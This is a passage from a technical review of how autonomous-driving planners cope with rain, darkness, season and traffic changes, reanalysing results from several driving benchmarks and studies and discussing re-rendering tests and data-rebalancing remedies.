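These two averages seem to come from different planners, although Mallak and Maalouf conclude from them that moderate rain is fairly harmless and darkness is not. In the 16 environments for which they list individual scores, rain occurs only in the city, so rain was never the only change for a planner trained on rural roads. The only planner they describe as trained on dry city roads used BLIP-2, the best of their image-processing networks, and had the most varied training. It succeeded in 93.1% of episodes in urban rain, 6.9 points below a perfect score, which matches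 the reported drop for rain.

The 31% for darkness, by contrast, appears to be an average that includes much weaker planners. A planner that also used BLIP-2, but had trained only on rural summer days, lost 7.9 points on rural roads at night. The results therefore give little reason to think that a given planner handles rain better than darkness.

### Whether the roads were the same

In CARLA, an experimenter can render the same street in sunshine and in rain. VISTA relies on filmed recordings, so changing from day to night requires a different recording. Mallak and Maalouf matched the labels of the other four factors but do not say that they matched the roads. Their scores for planners with BLIP-2 suggest that the recordings also differ in ways the labels do not cover. The table gives success rates in per cent. Unless stated otherwise, all environments are dry, in summer and with cars. A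 dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| Test environment | Trained on rural day | Rural night added | Urban day also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural day | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Rural night | 92.1 | – | – |
| Rural night, animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Rural winter day, snow | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |
| Urban day | 60.6 | 70.1 | – |
| Urban night | 84.8 | 89.2 | – |
| Urban day, rain | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |

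The planner in the first column had trained only on dry rural roads in daylight, but in the city it did 24 points better at night than by day, and 20 points better in rain than in dry weather. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore important edges at night. This could explain why darkness does little harm in a city, but it hardly explains why darkness helps so much, and it doesn't explain why rain helps. A simpler explanation is that the dry daytime city recordings came from a harder road, perhaps with sharper bends or more confusing markings. In that case, much of the 31% drop from rural to urban roads would come from one difficult set of recordings.

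### Day to night, and night to day

The BLIP-2 planner reached 92.1% on rural roads at night, so the dark images usually contained enough information to steer by. Poor visibility is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 31% average drop. Many of the weaker planners probably failed because they could not interpret dark images, even when the road was visible.

The planner's 67.4% drop from night to day cannot come from a lack of light, because a daylight image, apart from occasional glare, carries more information about the road than a night image of the same place. Mallak and Maalouf do not draw this stronger inference.

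Unfamiliar appearance alone could cause the drop, without any shortcut based on a confounder. At night, lane markings shine in the headlights against a black background, while by day they are pale lines on grey asphalt, among shadows, trees and parked cars. A network trained on night images may respond erratically to daytime ones, even if it never used darkness to predict anything.

A planner trained only at night also has little opportunity to learn a false link between brightness and traffic, because it would need recordings of both dark, empty roads and bright, busy ones. With night recordings alone, it might come to expect sparse traffic everywhere, but it could not learn to associate sparse traffic with darkness in particular. The experiment that swapped day and night traffic avoided this problem by including both day and night driving in training.

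The 67.4% figure is also less reliable than the day-to-night figure. Mallak and Maalouf do not describe the planners trained at night, or say how many there were or how many recordings they learned from. The daytime road may also have been harder than the night-time one.

### Several changes at once

Moving from a rural day to an urban night lowered success by 28.6% on average, slightly less than either change alone. Moving from a spring day to a summer night lowered it by 81.0%. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that the effects of separate changes are not additive, and that combining a change of season with a change from day to night is especially harmful.

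One planner's scores support the first conclusion. The BLIP-2 planner trained on rural days lost 39.4 points in the city by day and 7.9 points on rural roads at night. If these losses were additive, it would have lost 47.3 points in the city at night, but it lost only 15.2. However, the difficult urban daytime recordings could explain this pattern.

The evidence about season and darkness is weaker. The only spring planners that Mallak and Maalouf describe were trained on five recordings, and the only autumn planners on one, apparently without a pretrained network such as BLIP-2. Many of the summer planners had 14 recordings, and some had pretrained features. These differences in training may therefore explain why a spring planner's performance dropped by 81% and the summer planners' by 31%. To test whether season and darkness reinforce each other, researchers would have to run the same spring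 planner on a spring night, a summer day and a summer night, but the listed environments do not include a spring night.

The BLIP-2 planner's average success varied little with the number of changes, at 89.0% after one, 87.6% after two and 89.8% after three. Mallak and Maalouf take the rise at three as further evidence that some changes offset others. However, the averages cover five, seven and three environments, and only the first two groups include the difficult dry urban daytime recordings. Without those recordings, average success falls with each added change, from 96.1% to 91.6% to 89.8%.

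### Network design and pretrained features

Success rates in changed environments varied widely among planners of different designs trained on the same 14 recordings of rural summer days. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer, succeeded in 36.9% of episodes. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns throughout the image, succeeded in 40.4%. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other, succeeded in 57.2%.

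Pretrained features helped more. Mallak and Maalouf passed each image through a frozen network pretrained on a very large image collection, and trained only a small vision transformer on its output. Average success in changed environments rose to 84.0% with DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2. The networks' original training images probably included night, snow and city streets, so these conditions were new to the driving part of the planner but not to the part that processed the images. The improvement fits the view that unfamiliar appearance caused much of the original drop.

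The gain requires more computing time. The plain vision transformer took 16.8 milliseconds per decision, DINO about 2.4 times as long and CLIP about four times as long. BLIP-2 took about 2.36 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres.

Giving the planner 16 consecutive frames instead of one lowered the vision transformer's average success in changed environments from 57.2% to 49.2%. The 16-frame version completed only 61% of episodes even in its own training conditions. One possible cause is the copycat problem, which Chuang, Yang and colleagues describe in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) as a form of causal confusion. As with the brake lamp, the planner learns to repeat the expert's last action, which it can infer from the past frames. Such a planner brakes late or not at all when a pedestrian steps out. Mallak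 and Maalouf did not test their planners for this problem.

### More recordings and more varied ones

Mallak and Maalouf report that average success in changed environments rose by 11.8 points when they increased the number of training recordings from 5 to 14, but the season of the recordings also changed, from spring to summer. A planner trained on five summer recordings scored 52.4%, compared with 57.2% for the one trained on fourteen, so adding recordings from the same season raised success by only 4.8 points.

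They also recommend training in winter and snow if a planner will face one change at a time. After a single change, a planner trained in those conditions succeeded in 98.0% of episodes, compared with 77.0% for one trained in spring and 65.5% for one trained in summer. The comparison is probably unfair, because only one of the 16 listed environments differs from winter snow in a single factor, with animals in place of cars. The summer planner's single changes included darkness and city streets, while the spring planner faced only other seasons and animals. After two changes, the winter and summer planners had nearly equal success rates of 49.1% and 50.0%.

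Varied training had mixed results for the planners with BLIP-2. Adding rural night recordings raised success on urban roads by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, although they showed neither cities nor daylight. But it lowered success on rural roads at night with animals from 86.2% to 80.8%, where night recordings ought to have helped most. Adding urban daytime recordings as well raised success in urban rain to 93.1%, while success in snow fell to 94.1%. Training on several environments lowered success in the original one by less than two points. Varied training is therefore a sensible precaution, but these results do not show that night recordings prevent failures at night.

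### Weather and traffic density at a roundabout

For trajectory prediction, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *CARLA-Round*, simulated a roundabout in CARLA with every combination of five kinds of weather and five levels of traffic, from 300 to 1,500 vehicles per hour. The design therefore contains no link between weather and traffic for a model to learn. The 25 scenarios produced 449 vehicle tracks, and the researchers used 314 for training and 68 for testing.

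The best of the three models combined a recurrent network, which processes each track step by step, with a graph network, which represents nearby vehicles and their relations. Its average displacement error (ADE) was 0.345 metres. The error rose with each level of traffic, doubling from 0.24 metres in the lightest to 0.48 metres in the heaviest. Weather had a smaller effect.

| Weather | Programmed speed reduction | ADE |
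|---|---|---|
| Clear, noon | 0% | 0.28 m |
| Clear, sunset | 5% | 0.29 m |
| Wet road, noon | 8% | 0.31 m |
| Soft rain | 12% | 0.34 m |
| Hard rain | 20% | 0.42 m |

The error rises smoothly as the programmed speed reduction increases. Zhou and colleagues call the effect of weather non-linear and suggest that rain must pass a threshold before it matters much, but the figures can be explained without one. With about 14 test tracks for each kind of weather, the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

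Poor visibility cannot explain any of this, because the models receive exact vehicle tracks and no images. Weather acts only through the speed setting, and slower cars would normally be easier to predict because they cover less distance. One possible reason for the larger error is that Zhou and colleagues fixed the rate at which cars arrive. If every car drives 20% more slowly, each takes 25% longer to pass through, so the roundabout holds 25% more cars. Part of the apparent effect of weather may therefore come from denser traffic.

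Rain also increases the relative difference in speed between drivers. Zhou and colleagues programmed aggressive drivers to go 20% faster than normal and cautious ones 30% slower, then subtracted the reduction for weather from both speeds. Aggressive drivers are therefore 1.7 times as fast as cautious ones on a dry road and twice as fast in hard rain.

Traffic had more influence than weather partly because of the chosen ranges, since traffic varied fivefold while weather changed speeds by a fifth at most. On real German roundabouts, the best model had an ADE of 0.312 metres, compared with 0.187 metres for a model trained on recordings from those roundabouts. This suggests that the simulated cars move fairly realistically, but the comparison does not test whether they respond to rain as people do.

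### Rain that changes the picture but not the grip

Simulated rain often changes how a road looks without making it slippery. Zhu and colleagues compared ten driving simulators, including CARLA, and found that only their own, SceneFactory, automatically sets tyre friction from rainfall and road surface. In the others, unless an experimenter also changes the friction, a planner that slows down for rain arrives later and is no safer, and one that ignores rain can get a perfect score.

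SceneFactory calculates the friction coefficient, the ratio of the greatest braking force to the car's weight, from the type of asphalt and the depth of water on it. The coefficient is 1.1 on one dry surface and 0.86 under half a millimetre of water. The shortest stopping distance for a car with speed *v* and friction coefficient μ is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 50 km/h, this gives 8.9 metres on the dry road and 11.4 metres on the wet one, an increase of 28%. In a simulator that changes only the picture, the distance stays at 8.9 metres.

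Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one planner only on dry roads and another with wet roads in 10% of its simulated worlds. The second planner also received the water depth and surface type as inputs. On the moderately wet road, the two planners reached 78.0% and 77.9% of their destinations, so a measure that counts only arrivals, like the success rate in CARLA's original benchmark, would show almost no difference between them.

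The two planners differed in how close they came to crashing. Zhu and colleagues calculated the braking each car would have needed to avoid hitting a neighbour, and averaged the highest value from each episode. On the wet road, this average was 58.7 m/s² for the planner trained only on dry roads and 27.8 m/s² for the one that accounted for the water. On the dry road, the averages were 50.2 and 37.1 m/s². The second planner was therefore already safer on the dry road, but only the first became more dangerous in the wet.

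Both wet-road averages are far above the 8.4 m/s² that tyres can deliver at a friction coefficient of 0.86. The measure grows without limit as the gap between two cars closes, so a few near-contacts can dominate the average. The measure is better suited to comparing planners than to estimating crash risk.

Differences in simulated physics can matter much more than this. Zhu and colleagues trained a planner with a simplified model of the car's motion that left out suspension and sideways slip. It reached all its destinations under that model but only 47.3% under SceneFactory's fuller physics. The friction calculation has not been checked against measurements of real braking. It gives a coefficient of about 0.001 for 2 millimetres of water on one kind of asphalt, at which a car would need almost 10 km to stop from 50 km/h. SceneFactory's planners also used road geometry and the positions of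 other cars, without camera images, so these tests covered rain's effect on grip but not on what a camera would record.

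## Recorded drives re-rendered with different weather or light

Re-rendering changes the weather or light in a video of a real drive while keeping the road, the road users and their movements the same. A tester then runs the same planner on the original and the new version and compares the paths it plans. A simulator can also show one street in sunshine and in rain, but its street, cars and drivers are artificial.

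Suppose a fleet recorded a busy street at four in the afternoon. If a program re-renders the video as midnight, the tester can run the planner on heavy traffic in the dark without any recordings of busy nights. That combination may be missing from the planner's training data. In the notation of backdoor adjustment, the tester has applied *do*(*x*) to the brightness, so the hour no longer links brightness to traffic.

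If the edit worked and the planned path stays the same, brightness had no influence in that scene. If the path changes, the planner may have failed to detect a car in the dark, responded erratically to an unfamiliar image, used darkness as a shortcut, or slowed down out of justified caution. The change in speed helps narrow down the cause. A cautious planner would slow down at midnight. One that associates darkness with empty streets would speed up, but so would one that failed to detect the car ahead, so the tester should check which vehicles the planner detected.

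### From image filters to video diffusion

DeepTest (2018), an early system of this kind, applied filters for brightness, blur, fog and rain to driving images and checked whether a network's steering angle changed. DeepRoad (2018) replaced the filters with a generative network trained on real images of snow and rain.

Later programs took account of the scene's three-dimensional shape. Some reconstruct the scene from the video and then add weather to the reconstruction, which can take up to an hour per clip (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *AutoWeather4D*). Others use video diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video emerges. Text, a depth map or the original video can guide the process.

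These programs differ in how much of the original recording they keep. Some edit the recorded video. Others take only a description of the scene, such as the positions of the cars and lanes, and generate everything else. The second approach gives precise control over the time of day and the weather, but it may also change details such as the colour of a car or the texture of a wall.

### How Drive&Gen changes the hour and the weather

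The most detailed test of a planner on such videos comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Drive&Gen*, a study by researchers at Waymo, Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University. Their video model draws each scene afresh from five kinds of information:

- a box around each road user, with its position, size, heading and type (up to 256 boxes per frame)
- the road map, as up to 4,096 line segments
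- the position and orientation of the recording car
- the direction and height of the sun
- a label for rain or no rain.

The program calculates the sun's position from the local time, date and location, because six in the evening may be bright in one season and dark in another. Giving the model the sun's position worked slightly better than giving it the clock time. The researchers turn an afternoon into a night by changing only the time of day and keeping the boxes, the map and the car's movement the same.

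The video model was trained on about ten million driving segments, with 1% held out for testing. Each segment has 17 frames of 128 by 128 pixels, at 10 frames per second. If the camera covers an angle of 50 degrees, a car 1.8 metres wide and 50 metres away is about five pixels across. At this resolution, the video can show a dark sky or a shiny road, but it can hardly show raindrops or distant lane markings.

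The planner is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, adapted to driving. It receives a grid of nine successive images, the car's past positions and speeds as text, and an instruction such as "turn left". It writes the planned path as a series of coordinates. Re-rendering changes the images but not the text, so the planner still receives the car's speeds from the original weather.

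### A permutation test on planned paths

The average displacement error (ADE) can stay the same when the plan changes, because a path one metre too far left and a path one metre too far right have equal errors. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test that compares the planner's paths on the two videos directly. The planner can give a different path each time it runs, so the test compares sets of paths:

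1. The planner produces ten paths from the real video and ten from the generated one.
2. A program measures the distance *T* between the two sets.
3. It pools the 20 paths, splits them at random into two new sets of ten, and measures the distance again. It repeats this 1,000 times.
4. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a larger distance than the original split, the test counts the planner's behaviour as different on the two videos.

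If τ stands for a path from the real video and τ′ for one from the generated video, the distance is

$$T=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\min_{j}\lVert\tau_i-\tau'_j\rVert_2+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\min_{i}\lVert\tau_i-\tau'_j\rVert_2$$

where *M* and *N* are both ten. Each path is matched with its nearest counterpart in the other set, and *T* averages the distances in both directions. If the generated video makes no difference to the planner, the labels "real" and "generated" are arbitrary, and the original split should look like any random one. Even then, about 5% of scenes would fail by chance, so the highest pass rate to expect is 95%.

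A planner can pass the test without behaving identically on both videos. If its ten paths from one video vary a lot in speed, the test may miss a small slowdown on the other.

### What rain and darkness did to the planner

Wang and colleagues ran the comparison on 5,000 randomly chosen scenes. The errors are averages over the next 5 seconds.

| Video | ADE | Scenes that passed the permutation test |
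|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.7548 m | – |
| Generated, conditions unchanged | 0.8594 m | 69.62% |
| Generated, rain | 0.8736 m | 69.28% |
| Generated, midnight | 0.8760 m | 67.66% |
| Generated, no boxes for road users | 1.1216 m | 55.28% |

Replacing real video with generated video added 0.105 metres to the error, even with the weather and time of day unchanged. Changing the generated video to rain added a further 0.014 metres, and changing it to midnight instead added 0.017. Comparing real daytime video directly with generated night video would have shown an increase of 0.121 metres, about a seventh of it due to darkness.

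The permutation test gave similar results. When conditions were unchanged, 30% of scenes failed, although only 5% should fail by chance. Rain lowered the pass rate by 0.34 percentage points and midnight by 1.96. With 5,000 scenes, the standard error of each pass rate is about 0.65 points, so the drop for rain is negligible, but the drop for midnight may be real.

In the last row of the table, the video model ran without the boxes and put road users in the wrong places or left them out. This added 0.262 metres to the error, about 16 times as much as darkness did. Even such badly wrong traffic had only a moderate effect, probably because the planner can predict much of the next five seconds from the car's past speeds.

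Something other than darkness may account for part of the effect of midnight. When Wang and colleagues set every scene to noon, the error was 0.8653 metres, slightly higher than with the original hours. At 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. it was 0.8744 and 0.8747 metres, almost as high as at midnight. The difference between midnight and noon was only 0.011 metres, compared with 0.016 metres between all scenes with rain and all scenes without it.

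The effects in *Drive&Gen* are much smaller than the 31% average drop in success from day to night in VISTA, but the *Drive&Gen* planner had a far larger training set, which included night and rain, and was tested on the same scenes in both conditions.

An average over 5,000 scenes can also hide a shortcut that affects only a few. A rise of 0.017 metres could come from a trivial change in every scene, or from an extra error of 1.7 metres in one scene out of a hundred. Wang and colleagues do not break the results down by traffic density. If the error at midnight rose mainly in crowded scenes, and the planned paths there became longer, a likely explanation would be that the model had learned to treat darkness as a sign of empty roads.

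### Recorded nights and generated nights

*Drive&Gen* also reports the planner's error on real recordings made in rain and on those made between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. These results are an example of how a simple comparison of recordings can be misleading.

| Condition | Real recordings, compared with all real recordings | Same scenes re-rendered, compared with unchanged conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.099 m | +0.014 m |
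| Night | −0.018 m | +0.017 m |

On the recorded drives, the planner does slightly better at night. Wang and colleagues point out that there is less traffic then, which makes planning easier. When the traffic stays the same, darkness slightly increases the planner's error.

A planner that had learned to predict empty roads from darkness would produce the same pattern. It would do well on real nights, when the roads usually are empty, and worse on busy afternoons re-rendered as night. But a planner without this shortcut would also produce the pattern if night traffic were easier and the dark images a little harder to interpret. The small effect suggests that any such shortcut was weak in most scenes.

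For rain, the error rose about seven times as much in the recordings as in the re-rendered scenes. People may drive less predictably in rain, and the rainy recordings may come from different streets or busier hours. The generated rain may also be too mild, especially at 128 by 128 pixels. The two figures are not enough to determine how much each of these contributes to the difference.

### Training on the generated videos

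Wang and colleagues then used generated video to improve the planner. They trained one copy for a further 40,000 steps on real video. They trained another for 20,000 steps on one million generated videos, then for 20,000 on real ones. The table gives the copies' errors on real recordings, in metres over 5 seconds.

| Test recordings | Original planner | More real video | Generated, then real video |
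|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7548 | 0.7469 | 0.7333 |
| Rain | 0.8536 | 0.8482 | 0.8382 |
| Night | 0.7372 | 0.7328 | 0.7101 |

Training with the generated videos lowered the error by 1.8% overall, 1.2% in rain and 3.1% at night, compared with more training on real video alone. Wang and colleagues present this as better generalisation to unusual conditions.

The videos cannot have helped by weakening a false link, however, because the researchers generated them with the same conditions as the real ones. A busy afternoon remained a busy afternoon, and a quiet night remained a quiet night. Daylight was therefore as good a predictor of traffic in the generated videos as in the recordings. The planner probably gained from seeing each layout with different surfaces and vehicles, which would make it less dependent on incidental details. To weaken the link between daylight and traffic, the researchers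 would have had to generate busy nights and empty afternoons. (Other uses of generated weather in training belong with the remedies.)

The improvement is also measured on recordings in which light, weather and traffic have their usual correlations, so a model could score higher by relying more on darkness.

### Edited scenes with and without a reason to brake

A planner that ignored its camera would pass a test that changed only the weather. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SparseWAM*, therefore paired changes that should affect driving with changes that they thought should not. *SparseWAM* is a planner that forecasts how the scene will develop and then plans a path. Its encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, reduces each camera image to only 16 such lists, called tokens.

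The researchers chose 400 daytime images with a car 5 to 30 metres ahead and 400 with an open road. They used an image-editing model to make four sets of 400 images from these. The model removed the car ahead in the first set and added a pedestrian to the open road in the second. It changed the images with a car ahead into night scenes with street lights for the third set, and into scenes of heavy rain on a wet road for the fourth.

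Yang and colleagues did not compare planned paths. They fed each pair of images to an encoder and measured how far its features moved, as a share of their original size:

$$S=\frac{\lVert z(x')-z(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert z(x)\rVert_2+\varepsilon}$$

Here *z*(*x*) stands for the features of the original image, *z*(*x*′) for those of the edited one, and ε for a small number that prevents division by zero. The paper compares its encoder with three general-purpose ones.

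| Encoder | Tokens per image | Shift after a change to night or rain | Shift after adding or removing a road user | Road-user shift divided by night-or-rain shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseWAM | 16 | 0.520 | 0.736 | 1.41 |
| DINOv2 | 3,936 | 0.692 | 0.297 | 0.43 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 3,024 | 0.551 | 0.189 | 0.34 |
| Wan2.2 VAE | 756 | 1.061 | 0.206 | 0.19 |

Only SparseWAM's encoder responded more to the road users than to the weather and light. It starts from DINOv2, adds a small number of trainable weights, and learns which features help plan a path and judge whether a path is safe. Training increased the response to road users to 2.5 times that of DINOv2 but reduced the response to night and rain by only a quarter, so the features still contain a good deal of information about weather and light.

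Some of the difference from the other encoders arises because nightfall changes the whole image, while removing a car changes only part of it. If a car covers a tenth of the image and removing it changes the features there by as much as their own magnitude, the total shift is √0.1, or 0.32, even though the encoder has responded fully to the car. DINOv2's shift of 0.297 is close to that. SparseWAM's 16 tokens each draw on the whole image, so removing one car can change all of them.

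A shift in the features also doesn't show how the plan changes. A large shift caused by darkness might have no effect on the plan, or a small one might be enough to raise the planned speed. Yang and colleagues had both the planner and the image pairs, so they could have tested this more directly by comparing the planned paths. The comparison would need to separate night from rain, which the published ratio combines.

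The ratio also rests on the assumption that rain is irrelevant to driving, so an encoder would score higher if it discarded all information about the road being wet. The assumption is more reasonable for darkness on a lit street.

### Corruptions laid over the image

A simpler method adds artificial snow, rain or fog to the recorded images without changing the underlying scene. nuScenes-C does this for the validation recordings of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. It has 27 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. *DIVER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four planners on three of these corruptions. The table gives the percentage of planned paths that would collide with another road user's recorded position at 3 seconds.

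| Planner | Original images | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| MomAD | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| DIVER | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

SparseDrive's collision rate tripled in rain, while MomAD's rose by 41%. MomAD had the highest rate of the four planners on the original images, so a test in clear weather would have ranked it last. The differences between the better planners are small. The validation set contains about 6,000 annotated moments, and 0.25% of that is about 15 moments.

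Poor visibility probably explains much of the increase. *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such corruptions on detection alone by adding them to sensor data from CARLA. In a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road, a camera-based detector's score fell from 0.883 to 0.306 in rain and 0.072 in snow.

Overlaid rain is also a poor imitation of a rainy day. A filter that adds streaks but leaves a dry road and sharp shadows removes information without supplying the other usual signs of rain. A planner that had learned to associate a grey sky and a wet road with light traffic might therefore not use that shortcut on the filtered images.

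### When an edit changes more than the weather

An edit may make changes that the tester neither intended nor notices. If a program removes a cyclist while darkening the street, the planner is right to change its path, but the tester will attribute the change to the darkness. The 0.105 metres in *Drive&Gen* show that this is a serious concern with generated video.

Comparing two generated versions removes errors common to both, so the difference between generated midnight and generated noon is better evidence than the difference between generated midnight and real daytime. But the comparison does not remove errors that are more common in one condition. Night was relatively rare in the video model's training data, so its night scenes may be less accurate. A standard measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones was 40 with unchanged conditions and 493 at midnight. Wang and colleagues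 attribute the rise to the rarity of night scenes in the real videos, and judge the realism to be similar.

Human checks can catch some bad edits. In the *SparseWAM* test, two people inspected every edited image for missing changes, altered roads or road users, and visible flaws. They rejected and replaced 1.82% of the first attempts, about 29 out of 1,600. This is reassuring for single images of ordinary scenes, but thousands of videos are harder to check by eye, particularly for a small shift in a car's position.

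The shift in an object's outline can be measured by how much the outlines before and after the edit overlap, where 1 means a perfect match. In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an editing model on real videos of rain, snow and fog, paired with artificial clear versions. After they rewarded the model for preserving the outlines of lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians, the average overlap rose from 0.54 to 0.69.

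An overlap of 0.69 can result from a small shift if the object is thin. If a lane marking ten pixels wide moves sideways by two pixels, the overlap drops to 0.67, while the same shift leaves a car 100 pixels wide at 0.96. Ning and colleagues also warn that overlap between clear and bad weather is unreliable, because rain or snow can hide an object that is still there. They therefore calculated the reward on videos generated without a weather instruction, which tended to keep the original weather.

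AutoWeather4D is designed to prevent such changes by estimating the shape and material of each surface before adding weather. It then puts snow on upward-facing surfaces, makes puddles reflect light, and, for night scenes, calculates the light from headlamps and street lamps. A video diffusion model adds the final detail. Liu and colleagues compared it with other editors on 120 recorded scenes, each in rain, snow, fog and darkness.

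| Editor | Overlap of vehicle boxes | Similarity of vehicles' appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Ditto | 0.805 | 0.769 |
| WAN-FUN 2.2 | 0.888 | 0.794 |
| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | 0.913 | 0.837 |
| AutoWeather4D | 0.915 | 0.871 |

The best two editors kept vehicles in almost the same place on average, although an average over 27,360 frames could include frames in which a car moved or changed shape. In Liu and colleagues' examples, Ditto added buildings that were not in the recording. Another editor, WeatherEdit, left the hard shadows of a sunny day in scenes edited to show fog, rain and snow. A planner that used sunshine as a cue might respond to those shadows and ignore the added rain. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the planner did not rely on the weather.

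An editor can also score well on preservation by changing very little, so a tester needs to check that the weather has visibly changed as well as that the cars have stayed the same. Among the editors that Ning and colleagues compared, Wan2.1-VACE changed the structure of the scene least when it added bad weather, with a distance of 0.01 compared with 0.04 for RealWeather. But its videos scored 2.24 out of 5 for realism, while RealWeather's scored 4.99. A vision-language model gave the realism scores, so 4.99 doesn't mean that a planner would respond to the video as it would to real rain.

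Even the better editors have limits. RealWeather edits from text instructions and cannot place a puddle or a patch of snow exactly where the tester wants it. AutoWeather4D has difficulty with spray from passing cars and with heavy fog, which should hide distant objects without altering them. Both conditions are among the most likely to hide traffic from a real planner.

### Judging a wet-road path by a dry-road recording

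The planner may also be right to drive differently in the new weather. Wang and colleagues assume that a scene's layout largely determines the right manoeuvre, and that lighting and weather mostly do not. They therefore score the path planned in generated rain against the path a driver took on a dry road. They acknowledge that their permutation test assumes the same correct path in every condition and does not assess the consequences for road safety.

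Suppose the recorded car travels at a steady 50 km/h, and a planner that would otherwise match it perfectly slows evenly to 46 km/h over five seconds because the road looks wet. The planner ends up 2.8 metres behind the recorded car, and its ADE rises from zero to 0.93 metres. This penalty for careful driving is larger than the *Drive&Gen* planner's average error on real video, although the slower path may be the better one.

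In *Drive&Gen*, rain increased the average error by only 0.014 metres, so by the same calculation the planner probably did not slow down like this in many scenes. This is good if the planner is meant to ignore the weather, but worrying if it is meant to allow for the longer braking distance on wet roads.

The planner may not have slowed down for other reasons. Many of the scenes may have been in slow traffic, where drivers have less need to adjust to rain. The generated road may not have looked wet enough. The planner also received speeds as text, and these came from a driver on a dry road. Someone who has been driving at 50 km/h in the rain is usually comfortable at that speed, so a planner trained by imitation would tend to keep that speed.

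Changing only the light avoids most of this problem on well-lit streets, where the right speed is about the same by night as by day. For rain, a tester should measure whether the planner speeds up or slows down, which neither ADE nor the permutation test shows. Slowing down on a wet road in the same traffic may be sensible, but a planner that speeds up while still detecting every car has probably learned to associate rain with empty roads.

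An editor that can remove rain allows another test. The tester would re-render a real drive in the rain twice, once with its original weather and once with a dry road. Because the recorded driver was on a wet road, a planner that correctly slows down for rain should match the recorded path better in the wet version. A planner that ignores rain should match it equally well in both. The tester would have to withhold the car's past speeds because they would reveal how fast the driver chose to go in the rain.

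## Trials of remedies that change the data or the inputs

Engineers can counter a shortcut before training by changing the recordings a model learns from or the inputs it receives. Selecting or re-rendering recordings can make darkness a poor predictor of traffic, so training no longer rewards the shortcut. Hiding part of the image or adding a weather estimate leaves the spurious correlation in the data and only changes how easily the model can use it.

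### Selecting recordings for a robot arm

The clearest trial of data selection used a robot arm rather than a car. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to pull a book from a shelf. The arm had to pull vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. The two motions were equally common in the training demonstrations, but each occurred more often with a different background colour. The test always used a white background, which had usually accompanied the horizontal pull in training.

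The original policy succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%, 95% confidence interval 27–63%). It often pulled horizontally despite a book on top, and the book fell. After data selection, a new policy succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%, 95% confidence interval 65–94%). The two intervals do not overlap.

The selection has four steps:

1. The original policy performs the task *m* times (25 for the real arm), and each run *τ* gets a score *R* of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
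2. For every action in these runs, a program estimates how much each training demonstration *ξ* raised or lowered the probability of that action. It uses an influence function, which approximates the effect of leaving out an example without retraining.
3. The program adds up these estimates, weighted by the scores.
4. It removes the demonstrations with the lowest totals, and the engineers train a new policy on the rest.

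The total for a demonstration is

$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

where *H* is the length of a run and Ψ<sub>a</sub> is the influence of one demonstrated action on one action of the policy. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a low total. Here, these were mostly horizontal pulls against a white background. Nobody had to tell the program that the background mattered.

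Other selection methods failed. One trained a classifier to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, but the classifier apparently linked failure to the stacked book instead of the background. Another favoured consistent demonstrations, and therefore the horizontal pulls, which varied less. Similarly, if a planner fails mostly on busy nights, or people drive less predictably then, a fleet operator's filter might discard those recordings as poor data and so strengthen the false link.

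Agia and colleagues never tested the arm with the other background, so they would have missed any overcorrection there. The method also requires runs in which the shortcut causes failures. For a planner, that means driving on busy streets at night, presumably in a simulator. Estimating influence takes about as much computing as training the policy, which is a lot for a large fleet.

Selection also discards data. In the worked example with 10,000 recordings, only 250 show a busy road at night and only 250 show an empty road in daylight. Selecting equal numbers of all four combinations would leave 1,000 recordings, whereas reweighting gave an effective sample size of about 1,900.

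### Rebalancing driving recordings

The closest driving examples are world models, which generate video of how a traffic scene might continue and do not control a car. *ZYT-World* (2026) sorted fleet recordings by combinations of weather, time of day, speed and navigation action, such as a left turn. It kept recordings of rare conditions and discarded some recordings of common ones. Day clips still outnumbered night clips by about two to one, and rain, fog and snow together made up only 6.3%. A filter for blurred images removed about 2% of clips, some of them because of heavy rain or snow.

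The developers did not sort by traffic density, so darkness could still predict empty roads in the thinned data. Sorting by speed is risky if the data are meant for a planner, because it can also remove the real link between rain and speed, as weighting by the manoeuvre can.

The developers of *HelloWorld* (2026) started with recordings that were 69.9% daytime, with night and rain each making up a few per cent at most. They balanced whole clips by labels such as "night" and, separately, short segments by the car's movement. The second step was necessary because a 40-second clip of a sharp turn consists mostly of straight driving. To decide which clips to remove first, they gave each clip a weight that depends on its rarest label:

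$$w_i=\max_{t\in T_i}\sqrt{\frac{N}{\max(n_t,50)}}$$

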